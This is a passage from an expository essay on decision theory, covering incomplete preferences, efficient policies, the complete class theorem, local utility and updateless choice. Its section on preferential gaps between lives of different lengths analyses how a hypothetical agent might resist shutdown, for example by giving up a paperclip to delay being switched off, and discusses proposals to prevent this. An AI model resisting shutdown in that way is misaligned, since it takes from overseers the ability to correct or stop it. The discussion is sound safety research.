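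This answers the claim that the agent's preferences have changed. It is less useful for predicting the agent, because once the plan begins, a complete ranking may explain everything an observer sees.

Petersen also considers agents that face choices they did not foresee. Suppose an agent gives up the egg for the album, expecting no further choices, and then unexpectedly gets a chance to swap the album for the egg less a dollar. To avoid ending up with something worse than it could have had, it must keep the album, even though it cannot compare the album with the egg less a dollar. Petersen calls this effect trammelling and shows that it has a limit, at least in decision trees without chance events. If the options divide into classes, so that the agent can compare any two in the same class but none in different classes, it always remains free to choose between the best members of the classes.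 If the unexpected choices bring no new options, there is no trammelling.

Another dispute is about the size of the decision trees. Wentworth argued that a small tree implicitly gives most possible trades a probability of zero, and he expected the examples in favour of incomplete preferences to matter less in a world with many opportunities to trade. Petersen replied that his results hold for trees of any size. Both can be right, because the theorem guarantees that the agent never follows a dominated plan, but a larger tree may leave fewer undominated plans that look different from a coherent agent's.

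For example, suppose an agent swaps the egg for the album, swaps back at no cost, and then refuses to give up the egg for the album plus a dollar. It has followed Thornley's rule, because it never chose anything worse than what it had turned down, and it still has the egg. No complete ranking fits these choices. In a complete ranking, the two swaps would mean that the egg and the album are equally good, so the album plus a dollar would be better than the egg, but the agent refused that trade.

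This inference works only if each swap might have been the last. An agent that was sure of getting the egg back could safely give it up for a while, even if it preferred the egg all along. So suppose the agent knows from the start that the offers are equally likely to end after the first, second or third. It can compare its policy with waiting for the last offer and accepting it.

| Offers end after | Swap, swap back, refuse the last offer | Wait, accept the last offer |
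|---|---|---|
| The first | Album | Egg |
| The second | Egg | Egg |
| The third | Egg | Album and $1 |

Both policies give a 2/3 chance of the egg and a 1/3 chance of the album, but the album comes with a dollar only under the waiting policy. Waiting therefore ranks higher on every utility function that assigns the dollar positive value, so Petersen's rule excludes the swaps. But swapping never gives the agent something it ranks below what waiting would have given it in the same row.

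*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) contrasts two principles that correspond to these two comparisons. Stochastic Dominance requires an agent to prefer a gamble that gives the same chances of better outcomes, which here means waiting. Statewise Maximality permits any gamble that is certain not to turn out worse, including the swaps. Francis and Gustafsson defend Stochastic Dominance. If they are right, the shift from mushroom to pepperoni in Wentworth and Lorell's example is a real gain, and an agent that knows the odds should not make the swaps. They would then be reasonable only for an agent that did not foresee the offers or could not estimate their chances. Real agents are often in that position, but such swaps become rarer as an agent gets better at planning.

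### Gaps between lives of different lengths

Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to stop artificial agents from resisting shutdown. He calls a possible life of an agent a trajectory, and proposes training agents to have preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. Indifference between different lengths would not be enough, because an agent that is indifferent between a short trajectory and a long one will prefer the long one if it improves even slightly, and may then resist shutdown. If the agent's preferences are instead incomplete, so that it neither prefers one trajectory nor is indifferent, it can still lack a preference after a slight improvement. In Thornley's proposal, it lacks one however large the improvement.

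He adds the condition that an agent with no preference between several outcomes will not pay to make some of them more likely. For example, someone who has no preference between the flavours on a prize wheel will not bribe the ice-cream seller to bias the spin. In the case of the egg and the album, this condition also favours waiting over the swaps.

Thornley illustrates the effect with an agent that wants only paperclips. It can allow shutdown or give up one paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely.

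| Choice | If it shuts down early | If it shuts down late | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised the expected total would resist shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the choices separately for each length. It allows shutdown because doing so gives it one more paperclip in both columns.

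When one lottery has higher expected utility at some lengths and lower at others, further conditions lead the agent to add up each lottery's expected utilities across lengths, without weighting them by how likely each length is. The agent can then rank all the lotteries it will face in practice, because a competent agent never gives any length a probability of exactly zero. Thornley therefore says that his agents have complete preferences once they are deployed. The gaps in their preferences are between lotteries that differ in which lengths are possible, even if some lengths are possible in both.

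Even so, the ranking violates independence. Suppose lottery X offers a 0.1 chance of a short life with 10 paperclips and a 0.9 chance of a long life with none. Lottery Y offers an even chance of a short life with none or a long life with 8. The agent scores X at 10 and Y at 8, so it prefers X. Now mix each lottery half and half with a third that produces no paperclips and has an even chance of either length. In the mixture with X, the average for short lives is 0.05 × 10 / 0.3, or about 1.7. In the mixture with Y, the average for long lives is 0.25 × 8 / 0.5 = 4, so the agent now prefers the mixture with Y.

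No utility function fits these choices under the true probabilities, but one does if we treat the agent as believing that nothing it does affects how long it will run. Thornley describes the agent's behaviour in much the same way. On this reading, the agent is coherent in the loose sense that allows any probabilities, but Omohundro's prediction that it will resist being switched off fails. That prediction therefore depends on the agent acting on accurate beliefs about its own survival, as well as being coherent.

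Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions whether designers need gaps in an agent's preferences to get it to shut down on request. The theorem that motivates Thornley's proposal assumes that an agent does not care whether it has interfered with its shutdown button, only about what happens afterwards. Thorstad replies that an agent might care about respecting a request to shut down, or might take the request as evidence that carrying on would end badly. Such an agent could have complete preferences, satisfy every axiom and still shut down when asked.

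Thorstad also argues that gaps make agents miss out on gains. In a simple simulated world, an agent can press a button that extends its run from two steps to five, which gives it time to collect more coins. An agent with Thornley's gaps chooses at random between the two lengths, however many coins the longer run offers. Thorstad compares this agent to someone who reasons that they will be better off not having paid their taxes whether or not they go to jail, ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely.

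Thornley had answered a similar objection with the example of paying a shady character $10 to protect a car windscreen. The owner might refuse, reasoning that the $10 is wasted whether or not the windscreen survives. That is a mistake only because the owner prefers paying and having an intact windscreen to not paying and having a broken one. Thornley's agent has no such preference between a long life and a short one, so it loses nothing by its own preferences.

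Thorstad's coins measure how well the agent serves its designers, and by that standard the loss is real. This matters for the premise that advanced agents will not choose dominated strategies, which Bales based on the effort developers put into making systems competent. Developers judge competence by their own goals, so they may have reason to remove a gap in the agent's preferences even if the gap leaves the agent no worse off by its own preferences. They may also have reason to keep a gap that loses them coins if it makes the agent easier to switch off.

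## What must hold between separate choices if the whole policy is efficient?

A policy is efficient if no available policy dominates it. Resolute agents that violate independence and agents with preferential gaps can have efficient policies, so efficiency is a much weaker assumption than coherence. It still constrains single choices, because an agent that gives something up in one choice may be able to get it back in another for less than it received in exchange.

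### One exchange rate for every choice

Suppose an agent gives 3 apples for 1 orange in the morning and 1 orange for 1 apple in the afternoon. It ends the day with 2 fewer apples and the same number of oranges, so it would have done better to refuse both trades, however much it likes oranges. Either trade could be sensible by itself, the first for an agent that loves oranges and the second for an agent with little use for them.

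The agent can also waste apples when it only buys. Suppose it buys oranges at two markets, where the price rises with each purchase. Its last orange at one market cost 3 apples, but the next orange at the other would cost only 1. If it had bought one fewer at the first market and one more at the second, it would have saved 2 apples. An efficient policy leaves no such saving, so if the agent can buy in small enough amounts, the last bit of orange must cost the same at both markets.

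A Lagrange multiplier, a standard device for finding the best choice under a constraint, gives the general condition. Let *x*ᵢ be how far the agent goes at choice *i*, and let *a*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) and *o*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) be the apples and oranges this brings in, with negative numbers for fruit it gives away. If the policy is efficient, it yields as many apples as possible for its total number of oranges, O. At such a policy, small changes in any *x*ᵢ leave the following expression level, for some number μ:

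Σ *a*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + μ × (Σ *o*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) − O).

Setting its slope to zero for each choice gives

−*a*ᵢ′(*x*ᵢ) / *o*ᵢ′(*x*ᵢ) = μ.

The left side is the number of apples the agent gives up per orange for a small increase in oranges at choice *i*. The right side is the same for every choice. Efficiency does not determine μ, because an agent that loves oranges and one that hardly cares for them can both avoid waste with different values of μ.

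With more than two goods, the agent's exchange rates must also be consistent with each other. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky describes an agent that values an orange at 2 apples, a plum at half an apple and a strawberry at a tenth of an apple. It will give 4 strawberries for a plum but not 40 strawberries for an orange and an apple. It must then value an orange at 4 plums, or someone could profit by trading with it through apples.

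The two goods can also be money in two different states of the world. Suppose an agent accepts two bets on a coin toss. The first costs it £3 on heads and pays £1 on tails, and the second pays £1 on heads and costs £1 on tails. Together they lose £2 on heads and break even on tails. This is a weak version of a Dutch book, and we can identify the waste without knowing how likely heads is. To avoid such waste, the agent must give up money on heads for money on tails at the same rate wherever it can make that trade.

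Choices in different states need not match if nothing connects them. Suppose the agent trades 3 apples for its last orange after heads, but only 1 after tails. It wastes nothing if it can't move fruit between the two outcomes. But suppose that before the toss it can exchange apples on heads for apples on tails, one for one, and do the same with oranges. It could then trade 1 apple for an extra orange after tails and move that orange to heads, where it would save 3 apples by buying one fewer. Moving 1 of those apples to tails would replace the one it traded there, leaving the agent with 2 more apples on heads and no fewer on tails.

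### The hospital budget

Suppose Robert, the hospital administrator in Yudkowsky's example, can divide his $100 million between surgery and prevention however he likes. Spending *x* million dollars on surgery saves 40√*x* lives, and spending *y* million on prevention saves 30√*y*. These formulas are invented, but they are realistic in that each extra million saves fewer lives than the one before.

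Robert maximises 40√*x* + 30√*y* + λ × (100 − *x* − *y*), where λ has the same role as μ in the fruit example. Setting both slopes to zero gives 20/√*x* = λ and 15/√*y* = λ. The amounts that satisfy both equations and use the whole budget are *x* = 64 and *y* = 36, with λ = 2.5.

| Surgery | Prevention | Lives saved | Lives per extra $1 million, surgery | Lives per extra $1 million, prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
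| $50 million | $50 million | 495 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| $64 million | $36 million | 500 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| $80 million | $20 million | 492 | 2.2 | 3.4 |

At the best split, an extra $1 million saves 2.5 lives in either department, or $400,000 per life. Robert could give both department heads this figure and let them decide separately. If each kept spending until the next life cost more than $400,000, together they would spend exactly $100 million and save 500 lives. Using the same limit, Robert would buy the dialysis machine, refuse the transplant, and train nurses in hygiene, which saves 100 lives for $10,000 in Yudkowsky's list.

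The rates are equal only for programmes that receive some money and could receive a little less. If the first million dollars spent on a third programme would save one life, Robert spends nothing on it, and its rate stays at one life per million. Rates can also differ when an option must be funded in full or not at all. Yudkowsky imagines that Robert has $4 million left and cannot afford an option that saves 15 lives for $5 million, so he saves 8 lives for $4 million instead. He pays $500,000 a life when the unaffordable option costs about $333,000 a life, but no rearrangement of the remaining money would save more people.

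Someone else's rules may also prevent Robert from moving money between departments. Suppose a law reserves $50 million for each one. Robert would then pay about $354,000 for the last life saved in surgery and $471,000 for the last life saved in prevention. These prices look inconsistent, but he can't save any more lives under this law. We therefore have to know which exchanges were open to an agent before we can find waste in its choices.

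Robert may also care more about some lives than others. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, he moves $100,000 from saving eight old people to saving two children. If elsewhere he twice chooses to save two old people instead of one child, he ends up saving the same number of children and four fewer old people. He can value a child's life at any number of old people's lives, but he needs to use about the same number throughout the budget.

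### The complete class theorem

Wald's theorem, on which Yudkowsky relies, plays the same role for states of the world as the price per life does for a budget. *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory*, a set of University of Washington lecture notes, gives a small example. Urn 1 holds 10 red, 20 blue and 70 green balls, and urn 2 holds 40 red, 40 blue and 20 green. Someone draws a ball from one of the urns, and the agent sees its colour and must say which urn it came from. The agent loses 10 if it wrongly answers "urn 2" and 6 if it wrongly answers "urn 1".

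A policy fixes an answer for each colour, so there are eight policies. Each has an average loss for each urn. The last column averages the two losses with weights of 6/11 and 5/11.

| Colours on which the agent answers "urn 1" | Loss if it was urn 1 | Loss if it was urn 2 | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 5.45 |
| Green | 3 | 1.2 | 2.18 |
| Blue | 8 | 2.4 | 5.45 |
| Red | 9 | 2.4 | 6.00 |
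| Blue and red | 7 | 4.8 | 6.00 |
| Green and red | 2 | 3.6 | 2.73 |
| Green and blue | 1 | 3.6 | 2.18 |
| All | 0 | 6 | 2.73 |

For each colour, the agent's answer trades losses if the ball came from one urn against losses if it came from the other. Answering "urn 1" on green reduces its loss by 7 if the ball came from urn 1 and increases it by 1.2 if the ball came from urn 2. On blue, the same answer reduces the first loss by 2 and increases the second by 2.4. On red, it reduces the first by only 1 and again increases the second by 2.4. An agent that answers "urn 1" on red but not on blue therefore accepts the worse trade and refuses the better one. If it switched its answers for these two colours, it would lose less when the ball came from urn 1 and no more when it came from urn 2.

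An efficient policy must therefore prioritise the exchanges in the order green, blue, red. Only four of the eight policies respect this order, by answering "urn 1" on no colour, on green only, on green and blue, or on all three. The other four are inefficient.

The diagram plots each policy's loss for urn 1 horizontally and its loss for urn 2 vertically, so lower and further left is better. The letters stand for the colours on which the agent answers "urn 1".

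```
6.0 | all
4.8 | *                           BR
3.6 |     GB  GR
2.4 |         *                       B   R
1.2 |             G
0.0 |                 *                       none
    +-----------------------------------------------
      0   1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8   9   10
```

The asterisks mark a straight line through GB and G. Every policy lies on this line or above and to the right of it, which makes it a supporting line. All points on the line have the same weighted loss, 6/11 × (loss for urn 1) + 5/11 × (loss for urn 2) = 24/11, or about 2.18, and no available policy has a smaller one. We can tilt the line to touch any of the four efficient policies while keeping every policy on or above it, and each tilt corresponds to a different pair of weights.

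Rougier (2015) proves in *Statistical Decision Theory* that if there are finitely many states and actions, a policy is efficient if and only if it minimises the weighted average of its losses for some set of positive weights. The proof also assumes that there are finitely many possible observations and that the agent can choose between policies at random.

The easy direction to prove is that no policy dominates the one with the smallest weighted loss. If another policy did, it would have a smaller loss in some state and no larger loss in any. Since every weight is positive, its weighted loss would also be smaller, which is impossible.

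For the other direction, we start with an efficient policy. The points that would dominate it lie below it, to its left, or both, and none of them is available. When the agent can randomise, the available points include the whole line segment between any two of them, so they form a convex shape. We can therefore draw a straight line between the available points and those that would dominate the policy. The slope of this line gives the weights. With three states, a plane replaces the line, and the same argument applies to any finite number of states.

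### What randomising adds

*Complete Class*, an essay on the foundations of decision theory, shows why the agent must be able to randomise. Suppose there are two states and three actions, which yield 2 in both states, 1 in the first and 10 in the second, and 10 in the first and 1 in the second. None of the actions dominates another. But under any weights on the states that add up to one, the first action scores 2 and at least one of the others scores 5.5 or more. If the agent can choose between the other two by tossing a fair coin, it gets 5.5 on average in each state, which dominates the first action.

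That conclusion depends on the scale used to measure results within each state. Suppose the numbers are pounds, and the agent assigns utilities of 0, 9 and 10 to £1, £2 and £10. Tossing a coin between the other actions then gives an expected utility of 5 in each state, while the cautious action guarantees £2, which has a utility of 9. The cautious action is therefore efficient, and it is the best action if both states have equal weight.

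Using the theorem to identify efficient policies therefore requires a scale on which averages make sense. *Complete Class* gets this scale by applying von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem within each state, which means assuming their axioms, including completeness and independence. The complete class theorem then extends expected utility from single states to the whole policy, so it gives an agent that rejects expected utility within a state no reason to accept it across states.

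*Complete Class* suggests counting the coin toss as part of the state, and claims that independence then follows from efficiency. It only sketches the argument, and the example above shows a difficulty. If the agent tosses a coin to choose between the two risky actions, it gets 1 in some combined states and 10 in others. Where it gets 1, it does worse than an agent that takes 2 for certain, so the coin toss no longer dominates the cautious action. The argument needs a further reason to average over the coin's outcomes.

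*Let’s look for coherence theorems* notes that for single-turn games, its conjecture about undominated strategies follows from the complete class theorem. An agent that chooses its whole policy at the start is in effect playing a single-turn game, as the agent with the urns does when it fixes three answers in advance. Once the scale is fixed, the theorem can therefore apply to policies of any length in a finite decision tree. It doesn't cover the agent that refuses to guess a hidden number, whose policy is efficient but fits no weights, because the number of possible states there is infinite.

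Even in the finite case, an efficient policy need not be better than a given inefficient one. Answering "urn 1" on every colour is efficient, with losses of 0 and 6. It does not dominate answering "urn 1" only on green and red, which has losses of 2 and 3.6, and an agent might reasonably prefer the second policy. Rougier makes this point about statisticians, who sometimes keep using a method they know is dominated because they don't know which method dominates it. He adds that dominance decides between two methods only if they take about the same resources to compute. Developers face the same limits when they try to remove waste from an AI system.

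### When can a weight be zero?

If an agent mixes a finite number of policies, it never needs a weight of zero, because the edge of the available set consists of flat pieces that meet at corners. For example, the horizontal line that touches the policy of never answering "urn 1" gives urn 1 a weight of zero. But we can tilt this line slightly, giving urn 1 any weight below about 0.15, and still touch only that policy.

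If the set of options has a curved edge, an efficient choice may have the highest weighted total only when some outcome has zero weight. Suppose an agent can pick any number *t* from 0 to 1, and receives 1 − *t*² on heads and *t* on tails. The choice *t* = 0 is efficient, because any higher number gives less on heads. But as *t* gets closer to 0, the loss on heads shrinks much faster than the gain on tails. Raising *t* from 0 to 0.1 loses 0.01 on heads and gains 0.1 on tails, while raising it to 0.01 loses 0.0001 and gains 0.01. If tails has any positive weight, the weighted gain exceeds the weighted loss for a small enough *t* above 0, so *t* = 0 is best only when tails has zero weight.

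If the set of available results is convex, an efficient policy needs a zero weight exactly when the agent could gain in some state with a loss elsewhere that becomes negligible compared with the gain. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) describes the same problem in group decisions. Such efficient points are not "proper" in the mathematical sense, and no set of strictly positive weights selects them.

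A policy can also have the highest weighted score without being efficient if some weights are zero. If tails has zero weight, refusing a free gift on tails scores as well as accepting it, although accepting dominates. In *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) give a condition that covers both problems. A policy is efficient if and only if it scores best in every round of some finite series of weighted comparisons. Each round after the first compares only the policies that tied for best in the previous one. Some weights may be zero in early rounds, but all must be positive in the last. The agent that chose *t* = 0 passes if the first round puts all the weight on heads. The agent that refused the gift ties in that round but fails in the second, where tails has positive weight.

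### Weights without beliefs

The theorem proves that suitable weights exist, but not that they are the agent's probabilities, even though the formula for weighted loss looks just like the formula for expected loss. In the urn example, answering "urn 1" only on green is the best policy for any weight on urn 1 between about 0.15 and 0.55, so an observer who sees only this policy can't tell which of these weights the agent uses, if it uses any.

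An agent can choose efficiently without any beliefs about the states. The lecture notes also derive the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. Under this policy, the agent answers "urn 1" on green and "urn 2" on red, and randomises on blue, answering "urn 1" with probability 9/22. The loss is 24/11 for either urn. An agent could choose this policy out of caution, without considering how likely either urn is. The policy still minimises the weighted loss with weights 6/11 and 5/11, because it is a mixture of the two policies on the supporting line.

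The weights also depend on how we measure the losses. Suppose we count every wrong answer as a loss of 1, instead of 10 for one mistake and 6 for the other. The policies on the supporting line are still best, but with weights of 2/3 and 1/3 instead of 6/11 and 5/11. An agent that cares more about mistakes with urn 1 and an agent that considers urn 1 more likely may therefore behave identically. To tell them apart, we need a common scale of value for both states, which we can't get from efficiency alone.

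The states in the proof can be people instead of possible worlds. *Complete Class* makes this substitution, so that a policy's results are what it gives each member of a group. An efficient group policy then maximises a weighted sum of the members' utilities, where each weight measures that member's influence. The result closely resembles a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, often used to defend utilitarianism, though it doesn't require equal weights.

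If the members disagree about what is likely, their influence changes over time. According to *Complete Class*, Andrew Critch showed that an efficient policy updates the weight on each member's interests by Bayes' rule after each observation. Suppose two partners start with equal weights, and one gives rain a probability of 0.8 while the other gives it 0.2. If it rains, the first partner's interests count four times as much as the second's in later decisions. Both agreed to this at the start because each gained influence in the outcome they considered more likely. An observer could use the changing weights to predict the group's choices, but the weights would measure influence, not anyone's probability of rain.

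### Small changes around a chosen policy

The urn example used average losses, so it already assumed expected utility within each state. Some agents rank whole policies differently, such as the agent that values a policy at its mean payoff minus 1/80 of the variance. Machina (1982) showed in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom* that much of expected-utility analysis still applies to such agents if the value they assign to a policy changes smoothly as its probabilities change.

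A smooth curve looks straight from close up. In the same way, a smooth ranking looks like expected utility when we consider only small changes to a policy. Machina's local utility function is the utility function that fits the ranking in this close-up view. If a change moves a little probability from some payoffs to others, the value of the policy changes by approximately

Σ (new probability of *x* − old probability of *x*) × *u*(*x*).

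For the mean-minus-variance agent, we can derive *u* directly. The variance is the average of the squared payoffs minus the square of the mean, *m*, so the value of a policy is

*m* − (average of *x*²)/80 + *m*²/80.

Adding a little probability to a payoff *x* raises the first term at a rate of *x*, lowers the value through the second at a rate of *x*²/80, and raises the last at a rate of 2*mx*/80. Together these give

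*u*(*x*) = (1 + *m*/40)*x* − *x*²/80.

In the earlier coin example, the agent gets nothing on heads and plans to take a certain 10 on tails rather than an even chance of 0 or 24. This plan has a mean of 5, so its local utility function is 1.125*x* − 0.0125*x*². Under this function, the certain 10 has a utility of 11.25 − 1.25 = 10, and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 19.8 = 9.9. The planned choice therefore has the higher local utility, even though the agent would prefer the gamble after tails if it considered only the outcomes that were still possible.

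The approximation is very good for small changes. Suppose the agent planned to gamble on tails only 1% of the time, which moves a total probability of 0.005. The local function predicts a loss of 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0005, and the exact loss is 0.00049875. If the agent gambled on tails every time, the predicted loss would be 0.05, but the exact loss would be 0.0375. The difference comes from the squared mean, which the local function treats as linear.

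This places a local constraint on an agent whose ranking violates independence. No small change to its chosen policy, at any step or in any contingency, can count as an improvement under the same local utility function. If one did, the agent would not have chosen the best policy available by its own ranking. The local function rises with *x* only up to *m* + 40, so beyond that point the ranking starts to reward waste.

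The same function gives an exchange rate between money on heads and money on tails. If the agent plans to take the 10, the slope of *u* is 1.125 at the payoff for heads and 0.875 at the payoff for tails. Since the agent knows the coin is fair, it would give up 9 small units of money on tails for 7 on heads. Money on heads is worth more to it because it has less money if the coin lands heads. An observer who assumed that the agent cared only about its average payoff would wrongly conclude that it thought heads had a probability of 9/16.

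A different policy generally has a different local utility function. If heads paid 10 instead of nothing, the agent would plan to gamble, with a mean of 11. The local function for this plan is 1.275*x* − 0.0125*x*², which gives the certain 10 a utility of 11.5 and the gamble 11.7. No single utility function fits both plans, although each fits its own local function. Bardsley (1993), in *Local utility functions*, gives a formula for the local functions of several common decision rules and points out that these functions do not stay the same under large changes in risk.

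A policy can also pass every local test without being the best. Suppose heads pays 3.5. The plan to gamble is then slightly better than the plan to take the 10, with a value of 6.624 compared with 6.618. But at the plan to take the 10, the local utility function is still higher for the 10. Gambling on tails with a probability below one half makes the policy worse than the original plan, and only a probability above one half makes it better. An agent that adjusted its policy in small steps could therefore remain at the worse plan, because it values mixtures of the two plans below the weighted average of their values. If an agent never values a mixture below the weighted average of its parts, and can mix any two policies, then passing every local test guarantees that its policy is the best.

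## When does the best policy also look best at each step?

The tests in the previous section compare policies from the start. An agent that has already seen a coin land can apply a stricter test by asking whether the act its policy prescribes is still best given what it now knows. The mean-minus-variance agent's plan fails this test after tails. For an agent that maximises expected utility, the best policy always passes if the agent has perfect recall (it never forgets what it has seen or done) and the rest of the world responds only to the acts the agent performs.

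### Splitting expected utility by observation

The urn example from the previous section shows why. The agent sees the colour of a ball and says which urn it came from, losing 10 if it wrongly answers "urn 2" and 6 if it wrongly answers "urn 1". Suppose it considers the two urns equally likely. The last two columns show the probability of each colour multiplied by the expected loss from each answer after seeing that colour.

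| Colour | Probability | Answer "urn 1" | Answer "urn 2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.45 | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| Blue | 0.30 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Red | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

A policy picks one answer from each row, and its expected loss is the sum of the three numbers for those answers. The best policy therefore picks the answer with the smaller number in every row, for a total of 0.6 + 1.0 + 0.5 = 2.1. After seeing blue, the agent gives urn 1 a probability of 1/3, so "urn 1" has an expected loss of 4 and "urn 2" about 3.3. These are the numbers in the blue row divided by 0.30, so "urn 2" is still the better answer.

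In general, if the agent makes one choice after an observation *o*,

EU(policy) = Σ P(*o*) × EU(act the policy prescribes after *o*, given *o*).

Each act appears in only one term, and the policy does not affect P(*o*), so the best policy must maximise every term in which P(*o*) is positive.

The same method works for a series of choices. Take any situation S that the agent might reach, and separate the runs that pass through S from those that do not:

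EU(policy) = contribution of runs that miss S + P(reaching S) × EU(rest of the policy, given S).

The agent's choices from S onward affect only the last factor. If the agent had a positive chance of reaching S and another continuation were better from there, switching to it would improve the whole policy. The best policy is therefore also best from every situation it reaches with positive probability. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, state that with perfect recall, a policy is optimal if and only if no other continuation is better in any situation it reaches. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, restate the result for statisticians who start from a single set of probabilities. The rule that is best before the data arrive remains best afterward, except for data that had zero probability.

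Under these conditions, an updateless agent and one that reconsiders at every step act the same way, so it doesn't matter when an agent chooses its policy. An observer who knows the agent's utilities and probabilities can predict its acts one at a time, as Omohundro did.

Like Hammond's derivation, the result does not constrain what the agent chooses after events with zero probability, including situations the agent avoids. Suppose it can take £3 or open a box, and after opening the box can take £2 or nothing. The best policy takes the £3 and may prescribe anything after opening the box, even taking nothing.

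This freedom weakens tests that change one act at a time. If the first prize is only £1, the policy "take the £1, but take nothing if the box is open" isn't the best. But changing only its first act would make it worse, because the agent would open the box and then take nothing. To find the mistake, we have to change both acts together or also test the policy from the point where the box is open, which the policy never reaches.

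### When others respond to the policy

In a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, someone who can reliably predict the agent's choices tosses a fair coin. On tails, she asks the agent for $100. On heads, she gives it $10,000, but only if she predicts that it would have paid on tails. Suppose the agent values money in proportion to the amount. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 and refusing is worth nothing, but after the coin lands tails, paying only loses the agent $100.

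The agent's ranking of policies satisfies every axiom, so the conflict has a different source from the mean-minus-variance agent's. What the agent would do on tails affects two terms of the sum, because it also determines the payoff on heads. An updateless agent counts both terms and pays, while an agent that considers only what is still possible counts one and refuses. Neither policy dominates the other, since paying does better on heads and refusing does better on tails. An agent that refuses therefore wastes nothing in the previous section's sense, although its policy has a lower expected value.

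A policy of paying still constrains separate choices. Suppose the predictor is right with probability *q*, so that on heads the agent gets the $10,000 with probability *q* if it would have paid and 1 − *q* if not. For a risk-neutral agent, paying is then better from the start if (2*q* − 1) × 10,000 is more than 100, so *q* must be above 0.505. Other attitudes to risk would move this threshold. But no agent that prefers more money to less could maximise expected utility from the start by paying when *q* is 0.6 and refusing when *q* is 0.9.

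Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask whether step-by-step reasoning can be made to agree with the best policy in such cases. They start with Newcomb's problem. An agent can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. A policy of taking only the opaque box is worth $1 million, and a policy of taking both is worth $1,000. Yet under causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it causes, the agent should take both, because the choice can't change what is in the opaque box and the transparent box adds $1,000.

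However, the predictor might work by simulating the agent, in which case the agent cannot tell whether it is real or simulated. If it considers these equally likely, taking one box is better by 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500, even by causal reasoning. The same reasoning applies to the mugging, where an agent that sees tails might be a simulation that the predictor is running after heads to decide whether to give it the money. If the two possibilities are equally likely, paying gains 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, the same as the value of a policy of paying before the toss.

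Cooper and colleagues extend this to any case in which other people's behaviour changes smoothly with the agent's policy, even if nobody runs a simulation. They show how to weight the places where the policy has an effect so that an act scores well at a single step exactly when shifting a little probability towards it would improve the whole policy. No such shift improves the best policy, so it also looks best at each step. The condition concerns only how the policy's value changes, so an observer can apply it without deciding whether an agent should believe it exists inside a predictor's mind.

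Other policies may also pass the test. In one of their examples, Dorothea and her twin Theodora each decide whether to testify against the other. Dorothea gets 3 if both stay silent, 2 if both testify, 5 if only she testifies and 0 if only Theodora does. Theodora decides twice and doesn't remember the first time when she makes the second decision. She counts as silent only if she is silent both times. If Dorothea stays silent with probability *p*, she expects Theodora to stay silent each time with probability 1/6 + 2*p*² − 4*p*³/3. Three values of *p* pass the test.

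| Dorothea's chance of staying silent | Chance that Theodora is silent both times | Dorothea's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 2.08 |
| 0.36 | 0.13 | 1.68 |
| 0.88 | 0.65 | 2.19 |

The last policy is the best, and the second is the worst. The second still passes because the curve of expected utility is flat at its lowest point as well as at its highest. Cooper and colleagues find that if other people's behaviour jumps when the policy changes slightly, no reasonable way of assigning the weights always lets the best policy pass.

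### When memory fails

Splitting expected utility at S also requires that the agent can change what it does after S without changing what it does anywhere else. An agent that forgets cannot always do this. Suppose it sees a fair coin land and can either stop or go on. Stopping pays 2 after heads and 0 after tails. If it goes on, it forgets the result and must guess it, which pays 3 if it is right and −6 if it is wrong. The best policy is to stop after heads, go on after tails and guess tails, which is worth 2.5 on average. After heads, the agent would rather go on and guess heads. But because it has forgotten the result, it must make the same guess after tails, where guessing heads pays −6. The payoffs are invented, but Piccione and Rubinstein describe an example with this structure.

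The best policy does pass a weaker test, which changes one act and keeps the rest of the policy fixed. If the agent is going to guess tails, stopping after heads is right, because it would lose 6 by going on.

Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example is the absentminded driver. A driver leaving a bar has to take the second exit from a highway to get home (payoff 4). The first exit leads to a dangerous area (payoff 0), and driving past both leads to a motel (payoff 1). The two exits look the same, and the driver cannot remember whether he has already passed one.

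If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He can do better by choosing at random. If he continues with probability *p* at each junction, his expected payoff is

4 × *p*(1 − *p*) + 1 × *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

This is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Now suppose he is at a junction and reconsiders. He always reaches the first junction and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so we can weight them 1 and 2/3. He assumes that he will follow the original policy if he comes to another junction.

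| Act now | If this is the first junction (weight 1) | If this is the second (weight 2/3) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 0 | 4 | 8/3 |
| Continue | 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 | 1 | 8/3 |

The two acts score the same, so he has no reason to change his probabilities of choosing each. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the best policy always passes this test when the weights are the probabilities of reaching each point. Dividing the weights by their sum turns them into beliefs of 3/5 and 2/5, with both acts worth 8/5. However, in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board gives a counterexample to the general claim. His example drops the assumption that the points an agent can confuse form separate groups. That assumption would fail for a driver who could recognise the first junction but not the second.

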